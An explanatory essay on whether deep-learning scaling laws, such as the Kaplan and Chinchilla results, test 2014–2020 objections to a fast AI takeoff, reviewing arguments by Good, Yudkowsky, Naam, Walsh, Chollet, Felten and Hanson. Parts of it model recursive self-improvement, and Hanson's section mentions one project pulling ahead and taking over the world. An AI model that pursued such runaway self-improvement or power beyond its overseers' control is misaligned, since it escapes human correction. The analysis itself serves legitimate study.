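# Power-law scaling in deep learning as a test of diminishing-returns objections to fast AI takeoff

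## What diminishing returns means, and what could test the objection

In the debate over how fast artificial intelligence will advance, "diminishing returns" means that each further unit of input, whether computing power, money or researchers' time, adds less output than the one before. Between 2014 and 2020, several critics used this idea to argue that AI could not improve itself explosively. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, has since supplied measurements that at first seem to conflict. The curves that led AI companies to spend heavily also show very poor returns, yet AI advanced quickly.

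OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each took about 70 times as much computing power as its predecessor, according to figures in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). On a curve that OpenAI published in 2020, halving a model's error takes about a million times the computing power. Even so, the best score on an index that pools many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

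Distinguishing progress per year from progress per dollar resolves most of the conflict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. He still saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop, because the economic value of each step up in intelligence rises so steeply. Forethought also points out that a large company could still afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before them.

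That explains how companies made progress by spending more and more money. It provides little evidence so far about whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement, which the critics doubted.

### Good's argument and fast takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

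The argument depends on each machine designing a better successor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a more recent version, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research staff as they get better at research, and the larger staff produces better AI systems. Limits on computing power or data could slow this cycle.

A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI in months or less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea, described a "hard" version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In this version, a system rewrites its own software or acquires much more hardware, so it can improve without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

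Fast takeoff and intelligence explosion are related, but either can happen without the other. An intelligence explosion is accelerating progress driven by AI improving AI, and if it starts slowly, it could take decades to matter. Conversely, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes a case where AI speeds up research tenfold, once, with no further acceleration. The world would then get a decade's worth of progress every year without an intelligence explosion.

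### Loss, compute, power laws and efficiency

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Its loss measures its error at this task, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39, and raising that probability to one in two would lower the loss to about 0.69. Part of the loss is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable.

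Some developers treat loss as the best single gauge of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it for comparing companies' models. Perplexity is loss on another scale (4 and 2 in the examples above). But loss describes a model only as it stands after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

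Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. GPT-4's training took around 2 × 10²⁵ of them.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square always quadruples its area. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10 per cent, which is close to the 2020 curve. A loss of 4.00 then falls to 3.60, to 3.24 and to about 2.92. If the starting model used one unit of compute, the first cut takes 9 more units, the second 90 and the third 900, and each cut is a little smaller than the last. Researchers usually plot this relation on logarithmic axes, where it makes a straight line that is easy to misread as a sign that returns are not diminishing.

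Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance than at an earlier date. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company with ten times the chips and three times the efficiency can train a model that would once have taken thirty times the chips.

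### Small gains and large totals

"Each gain is smaller than the last" describes marginal returns, the yield of the next unit. It leaves the total wide open.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh, one of the critics, gave the case most favourable to the objection. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he supposed that each generation of an AI system improves by half as much as the one before. If intelligence starts at 1 and the first gain is 1/2, the next gains are 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total never passes 2, even after infinitely many generations.

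But the ceiling comes from the halving. If the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, their sum eventually passes any number. It grows logarithmically, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million. There is also no ceiling if output is the square root of input, even though each unit of input adds less than the one before. In that case, 100 units give 10 and 10,000 units give 100. Walsh wrote only that the total *could* be bounded, which is right. Showing that it will be bounded requires evidence about how quickly the gains shrink.

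A process with no ceiling can still grow too slowly for a fast takeoff. If it needs a million rounds to get from 1 to 14, it is, for practical purposes, stuck. That can change if its output feeds back into its input.

Suppose 100 researchers take a year to double the efficiency of an AI's software, and each later doubling needs more work than the one before. With a fixed staff, each doubling takes longer than the last. If the researchers are instead copies of the AI running on a fixed stock of chips, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of copies. The table shows how many months each of the first four doublings takes.

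| Work needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Fixed staff | Staff doubles with efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 18, 27, 41 | 12, 9, 7, 5 |
| 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times | 12, 36, 108, 324 | 12, 18, 27, 41 |

Every row has diminishing returns, in the sense that a year of one researcher's work achieves a smaller fraction of each successive doubling. Yet with feedback, the top row accelerates, the middle row keeps a steady exponential pace and the bottom row slows down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the slowing case as one where each round of progress yields less than the next round requires. Yudkowsky called a similar range of outcomes explosion, combustion and fizzle. So the objection has to be about how steeply returns diminish. The exact condition for acceleration depends on factors this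 toy example leaves out.

The example also depends on counting in doublings. If we count raw efficiency instead (1, 2, 4, 8), the top row shows *rising* returns, because the first 100 researcher-years add one unit and the next 150 add two. Walsh similarly noticed that exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is linear on a logarithmic one. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, on which the same programs improved exponentially. A claim that returns to intelligence diminish therefore means little unless its author specifies the units.

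### Three return curves

A good deal of the argument over takeoff runs together three relations that could each have a different shape.

One is the curve from compute to model performance, which is the only one that scaling laws describe. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as the best measured link in the research feedback loop. It matters to self-improvement even when nobody is adding chips, because better algorithms act roughly like extra compute.

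Another curve relates research effort to algorithmic efficiency. It describes how much more work the next improvement takes once people have found the easy ones. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains already used up include removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Estimating this curve requires knowing how fast both efficiency and the research effort behind it have grown, and companies publish little about either.

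The remaining curve, from model performance to research productivity, describes how much more research gets done when the AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues call it the hardest of the three to measure. Part of the difficulty is that having better models is different from having more of them. Tadepalli observes that, under the standard economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work a given stock of chips can do on those tasks.

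The argument for a "fizzle" that Yudkowsky set out starts from the observation that most interesting computing tasks need exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance. It then extends the same logarithmic return to an AI's work on improving itself. The observation about compute and performance has held up rather well, but the conclusion is about research effort and its results, so it needs separate evidence. Walsh made a related point against the optimists, who in Walsh's view confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. That is a doubt about whether better performance makes research more productive, and no scaling law bears on it directly.

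The curves also have to be combined before we can use them to draw conclusions about takeoff. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, and elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. In the 2020 curve, one per cent more compute lowers loss by about 0.05 per cent. To use invented figures, suppose a one per cent fall in loss made AI researchers 20 per cent more productive. One per cent more compute would then make them about one per cent more productive. If the same fall in loss made them only 2 per cent more productive, the gain from one per cent more compute would be about 0.1 per cent. The elasticity of loss is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to work out how much compute raises productivity.

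The size of the returns to compute depends on how we measure capability, and they look very poor when we measure it by loss. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a measure built from Epoch AI's index, which gives an elasticity of performance to compute of about 6.5, so the returns look enormous. The choice of scale cancels out only when we multiply this elasticity by the elasticity of research productivity to performance, which has the least data.

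### What counts as vindication

Critics and proponents can both cite parts of this record in their favour. A critic is vindicated only if their argument implied an observation that the opposing view made less likely, and that observation was then made. If an outcome had a probability of 80 per cent under one view and 20 per cent under its rival, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by four. Had the probability been 80 per cent under both, the outcome would be consistent with both views but would not change the odds between them.

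The same standard applies to people who expected a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky asked for something similar in 2013, when he proposed that each side write down its return curves formally enough to state which assumptions the historical record had already falsified. Few participants did so, which makes them harder to judge now.

Some facts that people cite as evidence fail this test. There was no intelligence explosion by 2020, but both sides should have expected that, because Good's prediction begins with a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual work, and no such machine existed. Rapid progress during the 2020s is nearly as uninformative on its own. Compute was growing about fourfold a year, by the estimate that Forethought cites, and even steeply diminishing returns allow fast progress if the inputs grow fast enough.

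A more direct test would hold outside inputs constant. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration only for cases where AI systems can speed up progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The industry has never run this test because its spending has kept rising, so the evidence has to come from estimating each link separately. Even good estimates would cover only the range observed so far, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that returns over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve beyond that range. Such estimates are still evidence, and they should count for more when the measured value is far from the borderline.

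## The objections of 2014–2020 and what each one predicted

The critics who wrote between 2014 and 2020 had very few estimates of this kind. Most argued from small mathematical models or from what had happened in chess, physics and the chip industry, and several did so in blog posts. They disagreed about which step has diminishing returns, and the economist Robin Hanson had a different objection altogether, although people often treat these objections as a single argument.

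### Naam and the difficulty of designing a mind

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first posted in 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam suggested that designing an intelligence might be like simulating molecules in computational chemistry, where the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times the computation for a system twice as large. Simulating molecules was therefore still hard, although computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s.

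A follow-up post, quoted at length in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives a numerical example of the idea. In it, "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research, and a level-1 mind can build a level-2 mind. If difficulty rises with the square of the level, building a level-2 mind takes 4 units of work, so a level-1 mind must be able to do 4 units. A level-2 mind can do twice as much, or 8 units, so the best mind it can build has a level of √8, or 2.83. That mind can do 11.3 units and build one of level 3.36. In general, a mind of level *x* can build one of level 2√*x*. After level 2, the gains are 41 per cent, 19 per cent, 9 per cent and so on, and the levels converge on 4, because a level-4 mind can do 16 units of work and building another level-4 mind takes exactly 16.

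The original post puzzled readers because Naam wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and others discussed the figure in an online thread, where one of them used Naam's reply to a comment to trace it to an arithmetic error. Naam had divided by the square root of 2 when the model required multiplying by it. The updated post gives the same series starting from level 2, with a gain of 40 per cent, then 19 per cent, and a limit at double the AI's starting intelligence.

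Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of creating intelligence rises linearly, or almost linearly. The series does converge for any steeper rise, but the limit depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty rises with the cube of intelligence, the limit is 2.83 times the starting level. With an exponent of 1.5 it is 8 times, and with 1.1 it is 2,048 times. Most people would call it an explosion if the process produced a mind 2,000 times better at AI research than the one that started it, even though the series converges. Naam's conclusion therefore needs an exponent well above 1, and the only support for one is the analogy with chemistry.

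In the model, every generation also has the same hardware and amount of time. Naam left out Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and Gwern objected that fixed resources would apply only in a few cases, such as an AI permanently confined to one computer. A level-4 mind with twice as many computers could do 32 units of work and build a mind of level 5.7. Gwern suggested asking instead how much computing power the next doubling of intelligence takes. That amount rises steeply, but intelligence does not converge to a fixed limit, and its ceiling depends on how much computing power someone can obtain.

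Gwern also objected to the analogy with hard computational problems, because theorems about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of a problem that quickly becomes intractable. Yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and found a route within 0.05 per cent of the best possible for 1.9 million. Naam had allowed for approximate methods but warned that they can give wrong answers, which would be a serious problem for an AI redesigning itself.

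Gwern's remaining reply was that a small advantage can have large effects. The chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. That gap implies that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of single games but 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each added neuron presumably did less than the last, but humans can do things cats can't, such as going to the moon. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss an AI that stops at level 4, but they have less bearing on whether self-improvement accelerates, since winning by a small margin doesn't make the next improvement easier to find.

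Naam cited one real feedback loop as evidence. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. The loop helped to sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Naam added that the first AI to exceed a single human would still fall far short of the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work had gone into it. Naam also predicted that companies would do very little work on "strong" AI, because a self-aware system offered them no commercial advantage.

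Replying in February 2014, William Hertling agreed that a takeoff within days or weeks was unlikely and added a practical reason. If the first human-level AI fills 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each taking 12 hours to train and check, one round would last 1.4 years, because the AI would have no spare machines to run the tests in parallel. Hertling still expected a slower transformation. If computing kept getting cheaper at the usual pace, the same AI would need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty, and people could then run it everywhere.

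### Walsh, Allen and Greaves

Naam derived a ceiling from an assumption about difficulty, whereas Walsh supposed that each gain is half the last. If the first gain is half the starting intelligence, this limits the total to double the starting level. Walsh's ceiling is as sensitive to its assumption as Naam's. With the same first gain, the limit rises to 6 times the starting level if each gain is 90 per cent of the one before, and to 51 times if it is 99 per cent. Walsh also counts generations without mentioning how long they take or what resources they use.

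Walsh expected something like this because of the history of AI. Researchers had usually found plenty of easy improvements at the start and then got stuck. Machine-learning systems often reached a plateau on a task, and no amount of tuning got them past it. Recent advances in deep learning had come largely from more data and bigger networks, while people had worked hard for every improvement to the learning algorithms. Systems that had become better at recognising speech hadn't become any better at improving deep learning. Walsh therefore expected plateaus, and expected people to keep doing the algorithmic work. Walsh still thought that superhuman intelligence was only 30 or 40 years away, and doubted only that it would lead to runaway self-improvement.

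The scale of measurement was a problem for Walsh as well as for the optimists. Walsh observed that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, but defined the singularity as exponential growth on an "appropriate and reasonable scale" without specifying which. An optimist and a sceptic could both accept that definition and, by choosing different scales, each claim that the same record of progress supported their view.

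Walsh also drew on the "complexity brake" that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves described in a 2011 article. They argued that the more we learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge we need to describe it and the more complicated our theories become. They thought this slows progress towards understanding cognition. In Walsh's version, AI systems could improve exponentially and still fail to gain much intelligence, because the problems they have to solve get harder even faster. Some people argue that theoretical physics is already in this position. But the brake only matters for self-improvement if building a better AI requires a more detailed understanding of how minds work.

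*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) answered Walsh point by point. Two years earlier, Yampolskiy had himself written that diminishing returns would set in quickly once a self-improving system had used up the easy gains. The paper's reply to Walsh on diminishing returns was the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit but too slowly to help the case for a fast takeoff.

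Yampolskiy's other, more damaging reply is that a system may get better at finding improvements as it improves, so its gains need not shrink. Walsh's example leaves this out, because each gain depends only on the previous gain and not on how intelligent the system has become. Yampolskiy had no evidence that the effect is strong enough to prevent diminishing returns, and claimed only that undiminished returns were "just as possible". Yampolskiy also conceded that Walsh's strongest objection was probably the distinction between being good at tasks and being good at self-improvement.

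### Chollet and linear progress

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Its model came from *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), where he observed that the number of scientists had been growing about tenfold every fifty years, yet physics had advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He added that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while algorithms were "only a few times better". He concluded that science seemed to need exponentially growing resources to make linear progress.

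To explain this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact they can achieve. Over 100 runs, the first researcher collects an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet read this as an exponential decline, in which impact per researcher keeps falling by a constant factor. If so, exponential growth in the number of researchers can at most cancel the decline, and progress is linear.

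But those numbers don't decline exponentially, because the second is 39 per cent of the first, while the third is 79 per cent of the second. They are much closer to a square-root law, where total impact grows with the square root of total effort, which would give the three researchers 801, 332 and 255. This happens because researchers start with the discoveries that offer the most impact for the least effort. By the time the best remaining discoveries offer half as much impact per unit of effort, researchers have collected twice the impact for four times the effort. The pattern holds until they have collected about two-thirds of all the impact in the field, after which returns fall faster.

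Under a square-root law, exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing impact, at half the growth rate, until the field starts to run out of discoveries. Chollet's simulation supports the claim that later researchers achieve less than earlier ones, but the much stronger claim that progress is linear came from his choice of an exponential curve.

Chollet also applied the exponential curve to an AI that does AI research. Each discovery adds to the AI's knowledge, which speeds up its work, but each is worth less than the one before. If the discoveries are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, total knowledge never passes 2, so the speed-up levels off. The eleventh discovery then takes about as long as the tenth but is worth about a thousandth of the first. With fixed resources, the rate of progress therefore falls towards zero.

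Chollet conceded that an AI with exponentially growing resources could make linear progress, or better if the resources grew fast enough, and that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to find. Fast progress on growing budgets is therefore compatible with the model, but long-lasting acceleration on fixed resources would contradict it. Chollet offered no data and advised readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". A later note on the page credits a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen with providing some data.

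In his 2017 essay, Chollet made a broader argument. He described civilisation as a system that had been improving itself for thousands of years, in which books, computers and institutions account for much of what people credit to individual brains. He argued that a better brain would change little, because other parts of the system would become bottlenecks. He wrote that recursively self-improving systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement", where sigmoidal means following an S-shaped curve that levels off. He also denied that any complex real-world system grows exponentially.

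Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). His simplest answer was that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time despite bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. This refutes the claim that no complex system can grow exponentially, but it is weaker evidence about returns, because the economy's inputs were growing too. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* made the same point using output per person, which at least removes the effect of population growth.

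Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky disagreed. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but ran their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might speed up fiftyfold, while giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times faster might speed it up at most fivefold. He was assuming steeply diminishing returns to both inputs, but still got very fast progress because the increase in thinking speed was so large.

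In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky largely accepted that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he attributed this to human institutions and to human brains, which can't copy knowledge and so have to learn everything again in each generation. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that human minds working together achieve much less than their combined abilities would allow. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything that people had learned about the game. Both examples count against using civilisation's record as a limit on what a single AI could do. However, Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games and know who won each one. AI research mostly lacks such quick and reliable feedback, so the speed of AlphaGo Zero is a poor guide to the speed of self-improvement.

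### Felten and the chess ratings

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a more cautious argument in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He accepted that exponential growth was possible but pointed out that it needn't be explosive, since even a savings account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially. He argued that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human life, because turning computing power into things like better health has sharply diminishing returns.

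The main evidence was a graph of the best chess programs' Elo ratings, which rose in a nearly straight line over more than thirty years while computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. A 100-point Elo lead means the stronger player should win 64 per cent of the time, whether the ratings are 1500 and 1600 or 3000 and 3100. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence produced only linear growth in its ability to design other machines.

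Intelligence would then rise at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over a time *T*, it would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linearly. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, for example, it would increase about fifteenfold.

Felten and Naam placed the diminishing returns at different steps. Naam defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so a mind twice as intelligent does twice as much research, but the next mind is harder to build. In Felten's version, added intelligence yields diminishing gains in research ability. We still have the least data on this relationship, and chess provides little direct evidence about it because the chess graph relates computing power and algorithms to playing strength. Felten called the resemblance between chess and machine design "very plausible" but said nobody could know for sure.

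Felten's equation also implicitly measures yearly improvement in units of intelligence rather than percentages. Suppose design ability is the base-10 logarithm of intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 then has a design ability of 3 and gains 3 units a year, or 0.3 per cent. A machine at one million has a design ability of 6 and gains 6 units a year, which is only 0.0006 per cent, even though it is the better designer. If 3 and 6 were percentage gains instead, growth would be faster than exponential with the same logarithm. Percentages are arguably the more natural choice, since the computing capacity and the algorithms behind the chess graph both improved by percentages.

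None of this undermines Felten's conclusion that the burden of proof lay with people who expect an explosion. That conclusion is fair as a reply to Good, because one plausible model without an explosion is enough to show that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. But it is not enough to show that an explosion is unlikely.

### What the chip industry showed

The best evidence at the time about returns to research came from economists studying growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and measured both for a range of industries, products and firms. Wherever they looked, research effort was rising substantially and research productivity was falling sharply. In their leading example, computer chips, keeping density doubling at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers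 as in the early 1970s.

Naam's Intel example left out that the doubling time stayed constant only because the industry kept adding researchers. With a fixed staff, progress would have slowed, as the critics said.

The same figures are hard to reconcile with Chollet's expectation that exponential resources would produce linear progress. In chips, they produced exponential progress. Bloom and colleagues explained in the 2017 version of their paper that growth had remained exponential because research effort rose enough to offset its falling productivity. Some of the gap between Chollet's expectation and this result depends on how progress is measured, since the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially while the benefit to users or to science may have grown much more slowly.

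Work per doubling is the measure that matters for a feedback loop. If chip density doubled about every two years, the 18-fold increase over some four decades means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more work than the one before. A loop that doubles its own research staff stops accelerating only if each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the last. The chip industry was never in such a loop, because denser chips don't double the number of chip designers. Still, ideas can get much harder to find, by the standards of Bloom and colleagues, without getting hard enough to stop such a loop from accelerating. Their evidence was about human researchers, and it was unknown whether AI research had a similar exponent.

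### Hanson and the size of innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about fast takeoff since 2008. In a 2014 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he responded to *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom considered it likely that a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson was willing to believe that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and even greatly speed up economic growth. But he found it implausible that there would be a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than a single human to being able to take over the world.

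Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that a system with this breadth probably needs thousands of good, well-tuned modules. No single insight could improve all of them. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen the choice of overall architecture make a huge difference. A small project would therefore have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, while the rest of the world was also trying its best. If better software makes it easier to write more software, that helps competitors almost as much. A project that keeps its discoveries secret also gives up the revenue from selling them.

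In a 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Hanson compared intelligence to an economy. He said that Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy. No innovation had ever let one firm outcompete every other firm in every industry.

This objection is about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. It doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Even if every innovation helped as much as the last one, no single team would leap ahead if the world needed ten thousand innovations and thousands of teams were finding them. One team could also stumble on a single enormous insight even if returns generally diminished steeply. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson argued that a sudden local takeoff is unlikely because innovation "is rarely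 that lumpy".

The evidence came from other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson noted that in every academic field the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with a few modest jumps. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best Go players, was admittedly a lump, but Hanson thought that computing had produced similar lumps for seventy years.

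Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it needs one great discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, which Hanson thought high enough to justify preparing immediately. If it needs a hundred discoveries of similar size, each taking about two years, it will probably arrive within a few decades of the 200-year average, and almost certainly not next year.

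Hanson's 2014 post suggested that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and in 2019 Hanson still thought that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. Hanson had based an earlier estimate on asking experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come, and distrusted the forecasts of 40 or 50 years that surveys usually found. The same researchers gave much later dates when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs. This timeline is separate from the argument about lumpiness, which would still hold if human-level AI arrived sooner than Hanson expected through thousands of small innovations spread across many companies.

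Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's view seemed to allow no evidence against it short of the world ending. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson quoted the complaint and replied that two big lumps in a row would count, as would citations in recent machine-learning research that were much more concentrated than in other fields. In the AI Impacts interview, he added evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important feature of their architecture. Few others in this debate committed themselves so specifically. Citations are an imperfect measure, however, because a company may keep a large discovery secret, and then nobody can cite it.

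The table lists what each critic claimed and what we should expect to observe if the claim is true.

| Critic | Claim | Main assumption | Expected observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | AI that designs its own successors approaches a ceiling | Difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, while each generation has the same hardware and time | On fixed hardware, each generation improves by a smaller percentage than the last |
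| Walsh | Endless self-improvement can add up to a limited total | Gains shrink by a constant fraction, and skill at tasks doesn't bring skill at improving the learning algorithm | Easy early gains and then plateaus, with people still making the algorithmic advances |
| Allen and Greaves | A complexity brake slows progress towards understanding cognition | Better AI depends on a more detailed understanding of cognition | Each advance needs more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories |
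| Chollet | Exponential resources give linear progress | The impact of discoveries falls by a constant factor | Steady progress while resources grow exponentially, and stagnation once they stop growing |
| Felten | Machine intelligence may grow only like *T* log *T* | Design ability rises with the logarithm of intelligence | Much more intelligent systems are only slightly better at designing their successors |
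| Hanson | No single project outruns the rest of the world | Intelligence consists of thousands of modules, and large innovations are rare | Many developers advance together without large jumps, and human-level AI takes a century or more |

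## How model error falls with compute

Chollet drew on the history of physics and Felten on chess ratings, when researchers had only begun to measure returns to scale in deep learning. Some papers from 2001 had found power laws relating performance to the amount of training data. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) examined how model size and data grow together. But the results in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) did the most to persuade companies to build much larger models.

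### Fitting the line

Finding a scaling law requires many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then measured each model's loss on another 660 million tokens that they had kept out of training.

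For each amount of compute, the researchers found the lowest loss any model had reached. On logarithmic axes, these points lay close to a straight line, whose slope gives the exponent. The exponent was 0.057 in the raw data and 0.050 after a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. They left out one-layer networks, which didn't fit the line.

The corrected line held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of a bend at the high end. The shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel and stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

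Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each resource. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss when the resource doubles | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4 per cent | about 1,000,000 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1 per cent | about 9,000 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6.4 per cent | about 1,500 times |

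Each row assumes that nothing else limits the model. The exponent for compute is the smallest because extra compute has to be split between a bigger model and more training. Loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as much compute. The 70-fold increase in compute between GPT generations multiplies the loss by 0.81, so halving it takes a little more than three generations.

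The line can't stay straight forever, because text is partly unpredictable and so the loss can't fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their scaling laws eventually contradicted each other. Their method of allocating compute added data so slowly that, past a certain budget, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at a loss of about 1.7 and roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down there or earlier. GPT-4 later used more than 20 times that much compute, but by then researchers had a different method of allocating it.

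### The floor under the loss

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Under the 2020 recipe, ten times the compute meant training a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

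Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues largely to the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model and normally shrinks over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length. Partway through that schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a short run with a schedule matched to its length. This made training on small amounts of data look less effective than it is, and made bigger models look like the better use of extra compute.

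Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and clearly outperformed it.

They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *E* the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Both terms shrink as power laws as *N* and *D* grow, while *E* is constant.

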